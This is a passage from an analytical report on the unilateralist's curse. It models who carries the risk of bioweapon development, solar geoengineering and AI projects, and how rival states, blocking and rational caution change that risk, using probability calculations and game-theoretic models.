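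If high, medium and low mean 90%, 50% and 10%, an actor succeeds 0.36% of the time. A new tool that made all three easy steps certain would raise this only to 0.5%, while improving one of the low steps to medium would raise it to 1.8%. The hardest step matters most because doubling any one probability in a product doubles the result, and a step that already succeeds 90% of the time has little room to improve.

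The same fact settles part of a disagreement about how much AI tools help weak actors. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which is about an AI model for biology, cites Sandberg and Nelson for the idea that making several steps easier in effect shortens the chain. It judges that the model could ease four of seven steps, but calls this judgement subjective. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cautions that even very large help with the informational stages may do little for overall success while the physical stages remain very hard. Both can be right, depending on the chain. In the example of the thousand weak actors, where all eight steps are equally hard, making three steps certain raises the chance that at least one actor succeeds from 6% to 91%. In the six-step chain with notional ratings, making three steps certain hardly matters because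 those steps were already easy.

If a safeguard made an easy step hard, cutting its chance of success from 90% to 10%, the overall chance of success would drop from 0.36% to 0.04%. Sandberg and Nelson therefore recommend making sure that the steps are difficult enough and that actors cannot easily bypass them. The second condition matters because a well-resourced actor may get around a safeguard that stops everyone else.

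### Montague's argument that one step rules out almost everyone

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, presents an extreme version of the idea of a hardest step. He argues that a biological agent could cause a global catastrophe only if it spread by itself and was new to the people defending against it, and that somebody would have to develop it through repeated design and testing, like any other technology. In his view, the obstacle is finding out how a new organism would behave outside the laboratory, which he estimates is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps.

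Montague's reason is that an organism's spread depends mostly on its surroundings, which are vastly more complex than the organism itself. The developer therefore cannot predict how it will fare from knowledge of the organism alone, and has to test it, then retest it after every change. He thinks that better laboratory tools and AI do not remove this obstacle, because the developer lacks data about the environment, not intelligence or computing power. He concludes that only an actor with large resources and a deliberate intention to do harm could succeed. This excludes individuals and very small organisations, and also well-meaning scientists, even well-funded ones.

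According to their abstract, Sandberg and Nelson's main result is that powerful actors pose most of the risk, and weaker actors dominate only when there are few steps. Montague says they found that weak actors pose most of the danger as a class, though each is a small threat, and he presents his view as a correction. But a single very hard step that only powerful actors can pass strengthens Sandberg and Nelson's actual conclusion. Montague adds the claim that such a step exists and that nobody can get past it with few resources.

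That claim is plausible, but Montague has no measurements to support it. He offers the model because there are no empirical data on what modern biotechnology could achieve in hostile hands, and his figure for the difficulty of the step comes from reasoning about ecology and engineering. The figure also estimates effort, which does not translate directly into a chance of success. If a step takes ten thousand times as much work, a weak actor might find it impossible or might occasionally get past it by luck. If a million weak actors tried and each had one chance in ten million, the chance that at least one succeeded would still be about 10%. Sandberg and Nelson's S-shaped curve gives even weak actors a small chance at each step. Montague's claim requires that chance to be so close to zero that the large number of weak actors cannot make up for it.

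Montague answers the suggestion that someone might skip the testing and hope for the best. Most altered organisms do badly in the wild, he writes, so an untested new agent would probably fail to spread. An actor who chose a familiar disease instead would face doctors and governments who already know a good deal about it. The claim that an untested agent would probably fail is the one that most needs evidence. The argument about familiar diseases depends on governments using what they know, and such a disease could still do very great harm. Montague accepts this, saying that known agents are less dangerous, not harmless.

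An actor can also have a weapon without having developed it. Montague defines the actor as the developer and notes that somebody else may carry out the attack. He argues that solving the problem for one organism does not solve it for the next, which would make this barrier more durable than most. But if a large programme lost control of its finished work through theft or defection, a weak actor could skip the step that was supposed to rule it out. Large resources would still have been necessary, but someone other than the person who used them would have caused the disaster.

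Montague wants governments to put less effort into controlling access to biological tools and more into detecting large hostile programmes, which are costly and leave traces. This follows if weak actors have no chance of success, because access controls would then burden legitimate researchers without stopping anyone who could succeed. If weak actors have even a small chance, cheap controls on the easy steps still reduce it proportionally, as calculated above. A government therefore has a reason to keep such controls even if it thinks Montague is probably right.

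### States, groups and lone actors

Even if powerful actors carry most of the risk, the most powerful among them may not be the most dangerous, since they may have the least wish to use their means. If a state is a hundred times as able to cause a catastrophe as a violent sect but a thousand times less likely to try, the state is the smaller risk.

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson think AI companies and the institutions around them concentrate too much on a lone terrorist with a virus. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), published in *Time*, they write that this leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". They add that chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person each involve different technical steps, so a test for pandemic risk is a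 poor guide to the risks from these weapons. They partly blame secrecy, since companies lack classified intelligence about what states and terrorists are doing, and governments lack the companies' data about suspicious users.

They argue that a threat has been neglected, but they don't estimate how much risk comes from states, groups or individuals, and an under-examined threat isn't necessarily the largest one. Their argument fits the chain model in one respect. If each weapon has its own chain, each has its own likely perpetrator, and the safeguards for one weapon may target the wrong people for another.

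Others give states less weight because states have reasons to abstain. Montague thinks they mostly avoid biological weapons because there are easier ways to make war. The think tank CNAS (2024) also considers states unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. It does, however, mention the size of the Soviet programme and American concerns about four countries today. Montague therefore focuses on mid-sized organisations, such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, that are large enough to pay for the work, small enough to escape notice and malevolent enough to want the result.

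This is probably the most reasonable reading of the chain model once willingness varies along with power, but it relies on a judgement about motives, and there is little data to check that judgement against. It also considers only deliberate use, and a state that builds a weapon purely to deter others can still lose control of it by accident.

The most detailed estimates are for less capable actors. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the chance that a lone actor or a very small group causes an epidemic, and says that state misuse needs a separate analysis. His central estimate is 0.15% a year without further help from AI. It rises to 1.0% if AI systems enable another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and can also help plan an attack. The 90% range for the higher figure is wide, from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts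 and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1% and 0.6% for the two scenarios.

Righetti breaks the population down by training, so his figures can be used to look for the shift that Sandberg and Nelson predict. The table combines his estimates of how many people are in each group, how many of them could do the laboratory work, and how many of those would try. The shares are new calculations that leave out his allowance for people the authorities would stop.

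| Group | Number of people | Share of attempts by able people, before AI help | Share with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with a PhD | 150,000 | 53% | 9% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 35% | 69% |
| Others | 200 million | 12% | 21% |

Biologists are less than 0.1% of the people in the table, yet they account for 53% of the attempts at the start. When the work becomes easier, graduates account for the largest share. The chain model predicts this pattern, but ability explains only part of it. Righetti assumes that, before AI help, a biologist who can make a virus is ten times as likely to try in a given year as a graduate who can. If everyone able to make one were equally likely to try, the biologists' share would start at 7%. Estimates of who carries the risk are therefore very sensitive to assumptions about intent, which nobody can measure in a laboratory.

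The same pattern may not hold in every field. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine kinds of cyberattack and finds that AI does not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. In its models, the extra risk comes from more attackers and more attempts, as well as a higher chance of success and greater damage. The paper advises against relying on its exact numbers, but the lack of a uniform pattern is still a reason to be careful about applying conclusions from biology to other fields.

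### From deliberate harm to honest error

Everyone in the chain model intends to cause the event. Using each actor's chance of completing the chain as their ability in the weighted formula extends the model to honest mistakes. If everyone judges equally well, allowing for misjudgement changes the size of the risk but hardly changes each actor's share of it. With the usual 15.9% chance of misjudgement and eight steps, the strong actor in the example causes harm 6.8% of the time, and at least one of the thousand weak actors does so 1.0% of the time.

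That order can reverse if strong actors have better judgement. If the strong actor misjudges the step only a tenth as often, its chance of doing harm falls to 0.7%, below the crowd's. In this example, being ten times as careful offsets a power advantage of about two steps. Whether Sandberg and Nelson's result holds for honest error therefore depends on whether powerful actors also judge better, which is an open question.

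Montague concludes that well-meaning actors pose no threat of this kind, which seems to remove the curse altogether, at least for engineered organisms. He argues that a developer might get through one round of design and testing by accident, but that repeatedly improving the design takes intention. This is a good argument against accidental invention, but it shows only that the developer intends to build the organism. His conclusion also requires that the developer intend to do harm with it. The altruistic actors that Bostrom and colleagues describe also choose their initiative deliberately. A government laboratory could carry a dangerous project through many rounds because it believed that the knowledge would help defend the public. Such intentional work by a well-resourced actor would be a textbook case of the curse.

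His conclusion also depends partly on what his model excludes. He treats the escape of a natural pathogen from a laboratory as a separate problem of laboratory safety. That makes sense for a theory of engineered weapons, but someone assessing the curse would want to include a scientist who wrongly decides that the benefits of studying such a pathogen justify the risk of its escape. CNAS thinks policymakers have historically paid too little attention to the routine work of well-intentioned scientists.

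Honest actors will often also face a shorter chain of steps. A terrorist has to acquire skills and materials in secret while the police try to stop him, whereas a scientist who believes in a project may already have a laboratory, a salary and helpful colleagues. Sandberg and Nelson found that a shorter chain shifts the likely source of harm towards less powerful actors, so the view that a few strong actors dominate should apply less to error than to malice.

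Publication is the extreme case. *What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?* describes dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm, as particularly susceptible to the curse. Building something dangerous might take eight steps, but a scientist who already has a dangerous finding can publish it in one, and a junior researcher can do this about as well as a government.

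## The view that powerful states can hold weaker ones back

Some writers argue that far fewer actors can act alone than have the technical means to do so, because stronger actors can threaten weaker ones and block or undo what they do. This report has so far treated an actor's ability as a matter of its own skill, money and equipment, which assumes that nobody else interferes. That assumption is roughly true for a researcher who publishes a dangerous finding in an afternoon, but not for a government that has to keep a fleet of aircraft flying for decades while other countries object.

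Proponents of this view have developed it most fully for solar geoengineering, the sunlight-reflecting technology in the story of the twenty nations. In that story, the nineteen nations that decide against using it do nothing to stop the twentieth.

### Why a small state might not get far

In *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism*, the political scientist Horton (2011) argues that the fear of a "rogue" state cooling the planet is largely misplaced. He thinks people assumed the danger without examining such a state's situation, and that their fear slowed research and contributed to moratoria under two international agreements.

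Horton summarised his reasons on a mailing list at about the time he submitted the article. He wrote that a state's cooling programme can succeed only if other states' climate engineering does not interfere with it, the world also limits its emissions, and nobody deploys countermeasures. He considered the last condition particularly important. A small state has little influence over any of the three. If emissions keep rising, it has to spray more every year, and a great power that dislikes the result can release warming gases to cancel the cooling. Opponents could also impose trade sanctions, a point that Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019) take from the 2011 article in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*. Aircraft and airbases on the scale required are hard to hide and easy to attack, so the state would also need the means to defend them.

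This makes unilateral action look unlikely for anyone, but Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) exempt the two strongest states. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, they ask who could cool the planet by 1°C by 2050, a pace they do not consider sensible. The programme would need one to ten million tonnes of sulphur a year and perhaps a hundred to several hundred high-altitude aircraft of a kind that does not yet exist, and it would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. A very rich individual might be able to pay that, but only about ten states have aerospace industries that could build the aircraft: the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, India and Brazil. The companies in these industries depend so heavily on their governments that a billionaire could not simply place an order. Money is therefore not the main obstacle, which is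 a good answer to Armstrong's suggestion that most cities could afford such a project.

Of the ten states, Horton and colleagues think only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition. They use India to show how the two could stop a weaker state. China could cut off the ingredients that India's drug industry imports. It could also press Russia, which increasingly depends on it, to withhold the spare parts that India's armed forces need. Either superpower could also attack India's digital networks.

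Horton and colleagues test this reasoning against three Cold War disputes, which support it less well than they claim. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but France and China refused to join. France announced a switch to underground tests in 1974 and China made the same switch in 1980, apparently with American technical help in both cases. Horton and colleagues count this as a success for joint superpower opposition. But China carried out its first nuclear test in 1964, so two weaker states defied both superpowers for more than a decade. Such slow pressure is useful against fallout, which builds up over many tests, but not if a single test is enough for a catastrophe.

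The 1959 Antarctic Treaty talks fit the argument better, since Argentina, Chile and Australia dropped their objections once the superpowers agreed. In the remaining case, the United States planned to put a belt of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The Soviet Union threatened to destroy the experiment, but the Americans launched it in 1963 anyway and the Soviets did not carry out the threat.

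The argument also requires the superpowers to care about solar geoengineering. Horton and colleagues found that neither the United States nor China had an official position on it, and they accept that other states would be freer to act if neither felt strongly.

### The free driver

Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, draws a more worrying conclusion from the low cost of a sunshade, which he put at around $8 billion a year. He thought that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could put one up if unopposed. A free driver is the actor who wants the most of a cheap intervention and so sets its level for everyone. The more usual problem in climate policy is the free rider, who leaves others to pay for something that everybody wants.

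In the model, nation i prefers a level x_i of geoengineering, but the whole world gets a single level, y. Each nation loses λ for every unit of geoengineering above its preferred level and 1 − λ for every unit below it:

loss = λ(y − x_i) if y ≥ x_i

loss = (1 − λ)(x_i − y) if y < x_i

Weitzman assumes that λ is more than one half, meaning that too much is worse than too little. Adding geoengineering costs nothing, and no nation can remove what another has added. If y is below the level that the keenest nation wants, that nation can reduce its loss by adding more, and it will continue until y reaches its preferred level. Nobody wants to go any higher, and those who want less can do nothing about it. The only stable outcome is therefore:

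y = max(x_1, …, x_n)

Suppose three nations of equal size prefer geoengineering levels of 2, 6 and 10, and λ is 3/4. The nation that wants the most sets the level at 10, and their combined loss is 9. At a level of 2, the best level for the group, they would lose only 3. With no geoengineering they would lose 4.5, so in this example the free driver leaves the world worse off than if nobody had the technology. Weitzman proposes a vote in which raising the level takes a three-quarters majority and lowering it takes only a quarter of the votes. He proves that when λ is 3/4, this rule produces the level with the smallest total loss.

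Free driving resembles the unilateralist's curse because in both, the actor who most favors acting determines the outcome. In the curse, the action has the same true value for everyone, but the actors estimate it differently. In Weitzman's model of free driving, nobody is mistaken. A hot country wants more cooling than a cold one because it would gain more, and it would still want more after hearing everyone else's evidence. Pooling information therefore does nothing about free driving, though it can greatly reduce the curse.

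The two problems also call for different kinds of restraint. An actor that has made an honest mistake may reconsider when powerful states object, since their objections are evidence that it is wrong. A free driver learns only that others want something different, so powerful states have to penalise its programme or make it ineffective. Weitzman and Horton disagree mainly about whether they could. Weitzman assumes they could not, on the grounds that geoengineering is difficult to reverse.

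### Undoing someone else's cooling

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested free driving with 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students worked in teams of two, each representing a country, although the instructions never mentioned the climate. In the main part of the experiment, groups of six teams played 15 rounds. The ideal total production for the group was 2 units for two of the teams, 6 for another two and 10 for the remaining two. Every team began each round with 150 tokens, paid 4 for each unit it produced, and lost 10 for each unit of difference between the group's total and its own ideal.

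The keenest teams had a reason to keep producing until the total reached 10 units, because each unit cost them 4 tokens and saved them 10. A total of 6 would have maximized the group's combined earnings. The groups produced 9.8 units on average and earned 82% of the maximum, with the keenest teams supplying 86% of the effort. The keenest teams earned 115 tokens a round, while those who wanted the least earned 70.

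In half the groups, teams could also cancel out what others produced. This represents counter-geoengineering, which Parker, Horton and Keith (2018), in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, define as using technical means to negate the effect of geoengineering. The average total in these groups was 5.97, almost exactly the best level of 6, but totals varied widely. Only 4.4% were exactly 6, while about 23% were zero or less and about 16% were 15 or more. Combined earnings fell to 34% of the maximum, half of what theory predicted. This variation reduced earnings twice as much as the effort teams wasted on cancelling each other out. Earnings fell from 115 to 23 for the teams that wanted the most, and also fell for the teams that wanted the least, from 70 to 33.

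This is good evidence that free driving happens among equals, though with only six groups in each condition the exact figures are uncertain. It cannot show whether stronger actors restrain weaker ones, because every team had the same budget and power to cancel, nobody could impose sanctions, and the teams could not negotiate.

Heyen and colleagues ask whether the threat of counter-geoengineering could lead countries to agree before anyone acts. Their main model has two countries that prefer different temperatures. A country's climate losses grow with the square of the gap between the actual temperature and its preferred one, and its costs grow with the square of how much it cools or warms the planet. The countries can agree to cool the planet jointly, by the amount that minimises their total loss, or agree to a moratorium. If they do neither, each acts alone.

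The table shows one case, in which country A wants 4.2°C of cooling and country B wants none. The losses, in billions of dollars, are new calculations based on the paper's estimates of costs and damages.

| Outcome | Loss to A | Loss to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cools alone and B cannot respond | 50 | 74 | 124 |
| A cools and B warms | 176 | 82 | 258 |
| Joint cooling | 52 | 35 | 87 |
| Moratorium | 158 | 0 | 158 |

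If B cannot respond, A cools the planet by 2.9°C. It refuses joint cooling because it does slightly better alone. If B has counter-geoengineering and the two fail to agree, A cools by 5.4°C while B warms by 3.7°C, and both are worse off than when B could not respond. Both countries would now do better under either joint cooling or a moratorium, but A prefers joint cooling and B prefers the moratorium. Heyen and colleagues assume that the moratorium wins, because doing nothing is the status quo. Counter-geoengineering then stops the free driver but raises the total loss from 124 to 158. Joint cooling would have lowered it to 87.

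A country that stops a free driver will therefore not always make the world better off. The threat is also hypothetical for now, since counter-geoengineering does not exist. If it proved vastly more expensive than cooling, the free driver would regain control in the model. The model also treats the two countries as equally powerful. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* describes a less equal world, in which sanctions or military threats might deter small states, but other countries might have few ways to stop a powerful one.

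### Adding blocking to the formula

The weighted formula can include this kind of restraint. Let b_i be the probability that others deter, stop or reverse actor i's attempt when it would otherwise have succeeded. The chance that at least one actor does harm by mistake becomes:

P = 1 − ∏(1 − a_i(1 − b_i)p_i)

This extension and the figures based on it are new. If the ten states that Horton and colleagues consider technically capable each have an ability of 1 and the usual 15.9% chance of misjudgement, P is 82.2% without blocking. If the United States and China always stop the other eight but cannot stop each other, P falls to 29.2%, and the effective number of actors drops from ten to two. If they stop each of the others 90% of the time, P is 37.7%.

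Pressure on the eight weaker states can't bring P below 29.2%, because the two strongest states account for that much by themselves. Horton and colleagues think it is impossible to know in the abstract whether one superpower could stop the other. If each had a 50% chance of stopping the other, and the eight weaker states were always stopped, P would be 15.2%.

Blocking reduces the risk much less where ability is already concentrated in one actor. For the five actors with abilities of 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, P was 26.8%. If the strongest stops each of the others nine times out of ten, P falls to 17.0%, of which the strongest alone accounts for 15.9 percentage points. Powerful states therefore reduce the risk most where many weaker actors already have the technical means.

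So far we have assumed that superpowers always recognise a harmful step when another state attempts it, but they can misjudge it too. In the example of the ten states, this makes no difference to P, because a superpower that mistakes the step for a good one will take it itself, so the harm occurs whether or not it also lets a weaker state through. P can change, however, if a superpower sees the harm but does nothing. It may be busy with a war, for instance, or need the weaker state as an ally.

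Blocking can stop good steps too. Suppose either superpower could veto any attempt, including the other's, and did so whenever it judged the step harmful. A bad step (V* = −1) would go ahead only 2.5% of the time, but a good one (V* = +1) would be blocked 29.2% of the time. This reverses the unilateralist's curse, because one superpower's mistake would be enough to block a good step, as one permanent member's veto can in the Security Council.

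### Steps that are too quick or too small to stop

Opponents need time to notice an attempt, agree on a response and carry it out. Suppose this takes a year on average, and they are equally likely to stop the attempt on each day it continues. They would almost always stop a ten-year programme, but they would stop a three-month project 22% of the time and a one-day attempt only 0.3% of the time.

Solar geoengineering is unusually easy to block because it has to be sustained to keep the earth cool. As Weitzman notes, the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the earth by about half a degree, and temperatures recovered within a couple of years. Opponents can therefore still end a cooling programme after it has begun, although a sudden stop would quickly bring back the suppressed warming. By contrast, a scientist who posts dangerous data online has done the harm before anyone can object.

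When an act is brief and irreversible, a state can raise b only by deterring it in advance, which requires knowing whom to threaten. A state can warn another government about sanctions, but it can hardly warn every laboratory in the world. Threats may also work badly against people who are honestly mistaken, because a scientist who expects thanks for a discovery has little reason to think that a threat applies to her.

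Even a long programme can start small. Horton and colleagues point out that any of their ten states could begin on a scale large enough to affect the stratosphere worldwide but small enough for the government to deny doing significant harm to its neighbours. The superpowers might not think this worth a confrontation, and once the programme was running, attitudes to a larger one could become more or less favourable. SRM360's guide *Unilateral deployment* adds that one country's programme might lead others to start their own, perhaps because they want more cooling.

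The first to act might also be a group of states that the great powers would find awkward to punish. In *A Scenario of Solar Geoengineering Governance*, Schenuit, Gilligan and Viswamohanan (2021) imagine states vulnerable to climate change going ahead with solar geoengineering, and consider how a bloc of great powers might respond. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but sanctions against countries already suffering from floods and heat would be harder to defend than sanctions against a single rogue state.

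### Make Sunsets and Stardust

Private companies have already tested how governments react to very small-scale geoengineering. Make Sunsets, an American startup, releases balloons carrying sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. It launched its first balloons from Mexico in 2022 without asking permission. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would ban such experiments, and the company moved its launches to the United States. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its activities, and Florida made it a crime to release substances into the air to alter the climate. According to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026), the company had 13 months of cash left by December 2026.

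The case only weakly supports the idea that governments can stop whoever they want. Mexico responded after the launches, which led the company to move instead of ending its work. The private venture that fertilised part of the ocean in 2012 likewise went ahead before any government stopped it. Governments also had little reason to hurry to stop the balloons. If each carried two kilograms of sulphur, one degree of cooling would take half a billion balloons a year, even at the low end of the range. A company like this could become dangerous only with far better technology, and it would then be much easier to notice.

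Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that Stardust, a better-funded company, wants to sell to governments and that critics warn of the risks. Its business plan fits the argument that no company can cool the planet without a state behind it. But selling to governments could also give more of them the means to act. A state that bought the particles would have less to develop, although it would still need the aircraft and the power to withstand opposition.

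The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the earth's temperature. Lazard (2026), however, finds in *Planetary Power*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic edge from geoengineering, while governance lags behind. Both may be right, because great powers that see geoengineering as a strategic asset have more reason to stop weaker states from using it and less reason to hold back themselves.

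### Sabotage as a deterrent in AI

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply a similar idea to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if a state tried to build an AI system powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. Since every state can foresee this, each has a reason not to try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If it worked, it would restrain even the strongest state, which the other kinds of pressure mostly fail to do. It would also give contenders a reason to hold back, whereas in models of an AI race they cut corners. The main criticism is that rivals may not know when to strike, because AI progress is gradual and much of it consists of software improvements that outsiders cannot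 see. A state might attack an ordinary project by mistake and start a war, or it might wait for clearer evidence until the dangerous system already existed.

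## The view that careful actors correct for the curse

A careful actor might restrain itself even without threats or sanctions. The actors in the original model never ask why nobody else has gone ahead. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that this is irrational and that the curse depends on it. Unequal ability complicates the argument, because someone who has not acted may disapprove of the step or may be unable to take it.

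### What it means that nobody else has acted

An actor's choice changes the outcome only if nobody else acts. A rational actor therefore judges the step on the assumption that everyone else who could take it has decided against it. Their decisions suggest that the actor's own estimate of the step's value is too high. Sensible bidders at an auction reason the same way when they offer less than they think an item is worth, which economists call bid shading.

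Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires when the values of possible initiatives and the actors' errors both follow a normal curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54. With four, the threshold rises to 1, which is as large as a typical error.

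In the example of a harmful step with V* = −1, four actors who all use the threshold of 1 would take the step 8.8% of the time, compared with 49.9% if they trusted their raw estimates. But they would also miss a good step (V* = +1) about 6% of the time, which they would otherwise almost never do.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies the same reasoning to timing. An organisation that launches a campaign long before any of its allies would have is probably launching too early, so it should discount the benefits of an early launch more heavily. The essay also says this reasoning may need qualifying when several actors can make a difference only together and one actor's choice is evidence of what the others will choose.

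### Why following one's own impression is not an equilibrium

The formal argument comes from the theory of juries. If a jury must be unanimous to convict, one vote to acquit prevents a conviction, much as one actor can launch an initiative alone. A juror's vote therefore matters only when all the others vote to convict, and a juror who realises this may vote to convict despite private doubts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that this reasoning can make wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

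*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* adapts their model to a group of n scientists, at least three, who must each decide whether to publish a dangerous finding. Publication is equally likely to be good or harmful. Each scientist has an independent impression that is right with probability r, where r is more than one half, and all of them want the best outcome. Suppose that each publishes if her own impression is favourable. A scientist with a favourable impression is decisive only if the other n − 1 all have unfavourable ones. One of these cancels hers, leaving n − 2, so the chance that publication is good is:

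1 / (1 + (r / (1 − r))^(n − 2))

This is always below one half, and with three scientists and r = 0.75 it is 25%. She would do better to stay silent, so following one's own impression is not an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own).

But if all the scientists reason like this and stay silent, none of them can tell from the others' silence what the others think. Each should then trust her own impression and publish if it is favourable, which brings back the original problem. Scientists with favourable impressions can avoid this by publishing only some of the time. With fifteen scientists and r = 0.75, each scientist with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time.

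The table uses the same model to compare four ways in which fifteen such actors could decide.

| Method of deciding | Chance of taking a harmful step | Chance of missing a good step |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own impression | 98.7% | almost 0% |
| Each randomises as in the equilibrium | 42.6% | 17.7% |
| One actor decides for everyone | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Careful actors avoid more than half of the harmful steps that naive ones would take. As the group grows, the careful actors' chance of taking a harmful step settles at 42.3%, while the naive actors' chance approaches certainty. But 42.3% is still very high, and a group of careful actors makes slightly more mistakes overall than one of them would alone. The vote does much better because it uses everyone's impression directly.

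*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proved that the best strategy identical actors can share is also an equilibrium, and noted that giving them different roles might do better. The table's third row is an example. The paper also found that when an equilibrium relies on randomising, any single actor can change its probability of acting without making the expected outcome worse. An actor who is supposed to publish 15% of the time therefore has no particular reason to keep to that figure, although the group suffers if many members deviate.

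These figures apply when both mistakes are equally bad. An actor facing a possible catastrophe should require better than even odds that a step is good before taking it. If all the actors in a very large group require 70% confidence, they take a harmful step about 12% of the time but miss a good one 69% of the time. If they require more confidence than a single impression can give, nobody acts. For the worst catastrophes, the curse could therefore disappear among careful actors who recognise the stakes, and most of the danger from honest error would come from actors who don't recognise them.

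Much of the difficulty arises because the actors have to guess what the others think. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) extends the jury model to allow for communication and mistrials. Under fairly general conditions, honest voting is an equilibrium in this model, and unanimity performs better than any other voting rule. Potential actors who can identify one another and talk safely do better to ask what the others think than to infer it from their silence.

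### What silence reveals when ability is unequal

The models above assume every actor is fully able to take the step, so silence always means disapproval. But a weak actor may approve of the step, try it and fail without anyone noticing. The following extension and its figures are new.

Suppose the other actors follow their own impressions. If the step is good, an actor with ability a approves of it with probability r and succeeds with probability a, so the chance that nothing comes of it is 1 − ar. If the step is harmful, the chance is 1 − a(1 − r). Each silent actor therefore multiplies the odds that the step is harmful by:

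(1 − a(1 − r)) / (1 − ar)

At r = 0.75, this factor is 3 for a fully able actor, exactly enough to cancel one favourable impression. For an actor of ability 0.1, it is only 1.05. An actor who begins with even odds, has a favourable impression and sees nine silent actors of ability 0.1 should still put the chance that the step is good at 65%. If the nine are fully able, that chance is about 1 in 6,600.

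The calculation depends on how able the other actors are, not on the actor's own ability. Failure changes nothing in this model, so low ability reduces the good and the harm that an actor might do in the same proportion. The strongest actor therefore has the least reason to doubt itself. Among five actors with abilities of 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the strongest should put the chance that the step is good at 64% if it has a favourable impression and the rest are silent. In the same position, the second strongest should put it at 45% and the weakest at 38%.

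Only the strongest actor would then go ahead. If the others always hold back, the strongest learns nothing from their silence and can trust its own impression. A weaker actor that sees the strongest stay silent has even odds that the step is good, so it gains nothing by acting. This is therefore an equilibrium in which no actor needs to randomise. It lowers the chance that the five take a harmful step from 40% to 25%, but raises the chance that they miss a good one from 12% to 25%. Being careful improves the overall outcome much less here than among fifteen equals, because the curse was weaker to begin with.

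Unequal ability shifts Bostrom and colleagues' thresholds in the same direction. With two fully able actors, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54. If one actor's ability is only 0.1, the mutual best-response thresholds are 0.03 for the strong actor and 0.82 for the weak one.

This licence for the strong actor rests on a calculation that assumes the weak actors' lack of means is unrelated to their opinions. If a weak actor could have acquired the means but declined because it judged the step harmful, its refusal is as informative as a fully able actor's decision not to act. One such refusal among the nine weak actors lowers the strong actor's 65% to 40%. If all nine refused for that reason, the chance is again about 1 in 6,600, and a second, independent favourable assessment would offset only one of the nine refusals.

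A strong actor therefore has to find out why the others are weak. A laboratory's inaction says a good deal about a project's merits if it had the money and stopped after a safety review, but is no evidence if it never had the money. Inaction is also no evidence when an actor has never thought of the step. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that a fully able actor has considered it, that actor's inaction is as weak a piece of evidence as the inaction of an actor with an ability of 0.1.

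### Whether people reason this way

The evidence that careful actors correct for the curse is mixed. Lewis and colleagues found that people usually act alone too often. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation based on one of their experiments, shows how caution depends on group size. In the simulation, one of two boxes contains a prize. Each member of the group gets a private clue and is told how likely it is to be right. The group opens box A unless at least one member chooses box B.

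In the simulation, people in groups of three require about 76% confidence before choosing box B, close to the ideal of 75%. In a group of fifty, they require about 77% when they should require 97%. This is mildly reassuring about dangerous steps that only two or three actors can take, since ordinary caution is about right for groups that small. But if a technology spreads, more people will be able to act, and each may be no more careful than before.

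Jury experiments give some support to the view that people consider the cases in which their choice would affect the outcome. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six people voted under majority or unanimity rules. Under unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The groups' decisions matched the theory less well.

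Buyers did worse in an older bargaining experiment by Holt and Sherman. They made offers to a seller who knew more than they did, so they should have considered what the seller's acceptance would imply. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports that their average offer was 3.78 in the version designed to tempt them into overpaying. Fully rational buyers would have offered about 3.00, and buyers who drew no conclusion from the seller's acceptance would have offered 3.56.

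*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites a study in which companies bidding in federal auctions were impressively rational. Those companies may be a poor guide to how actors would handle catastrophic risk, since they could learn from earlier auctions. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation needed to correct for the curse, because real decisions seldom involve a known number of actors or a value that can be measured on a single scale, so they look for simpler rules.

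### The principle of conformity among unequals

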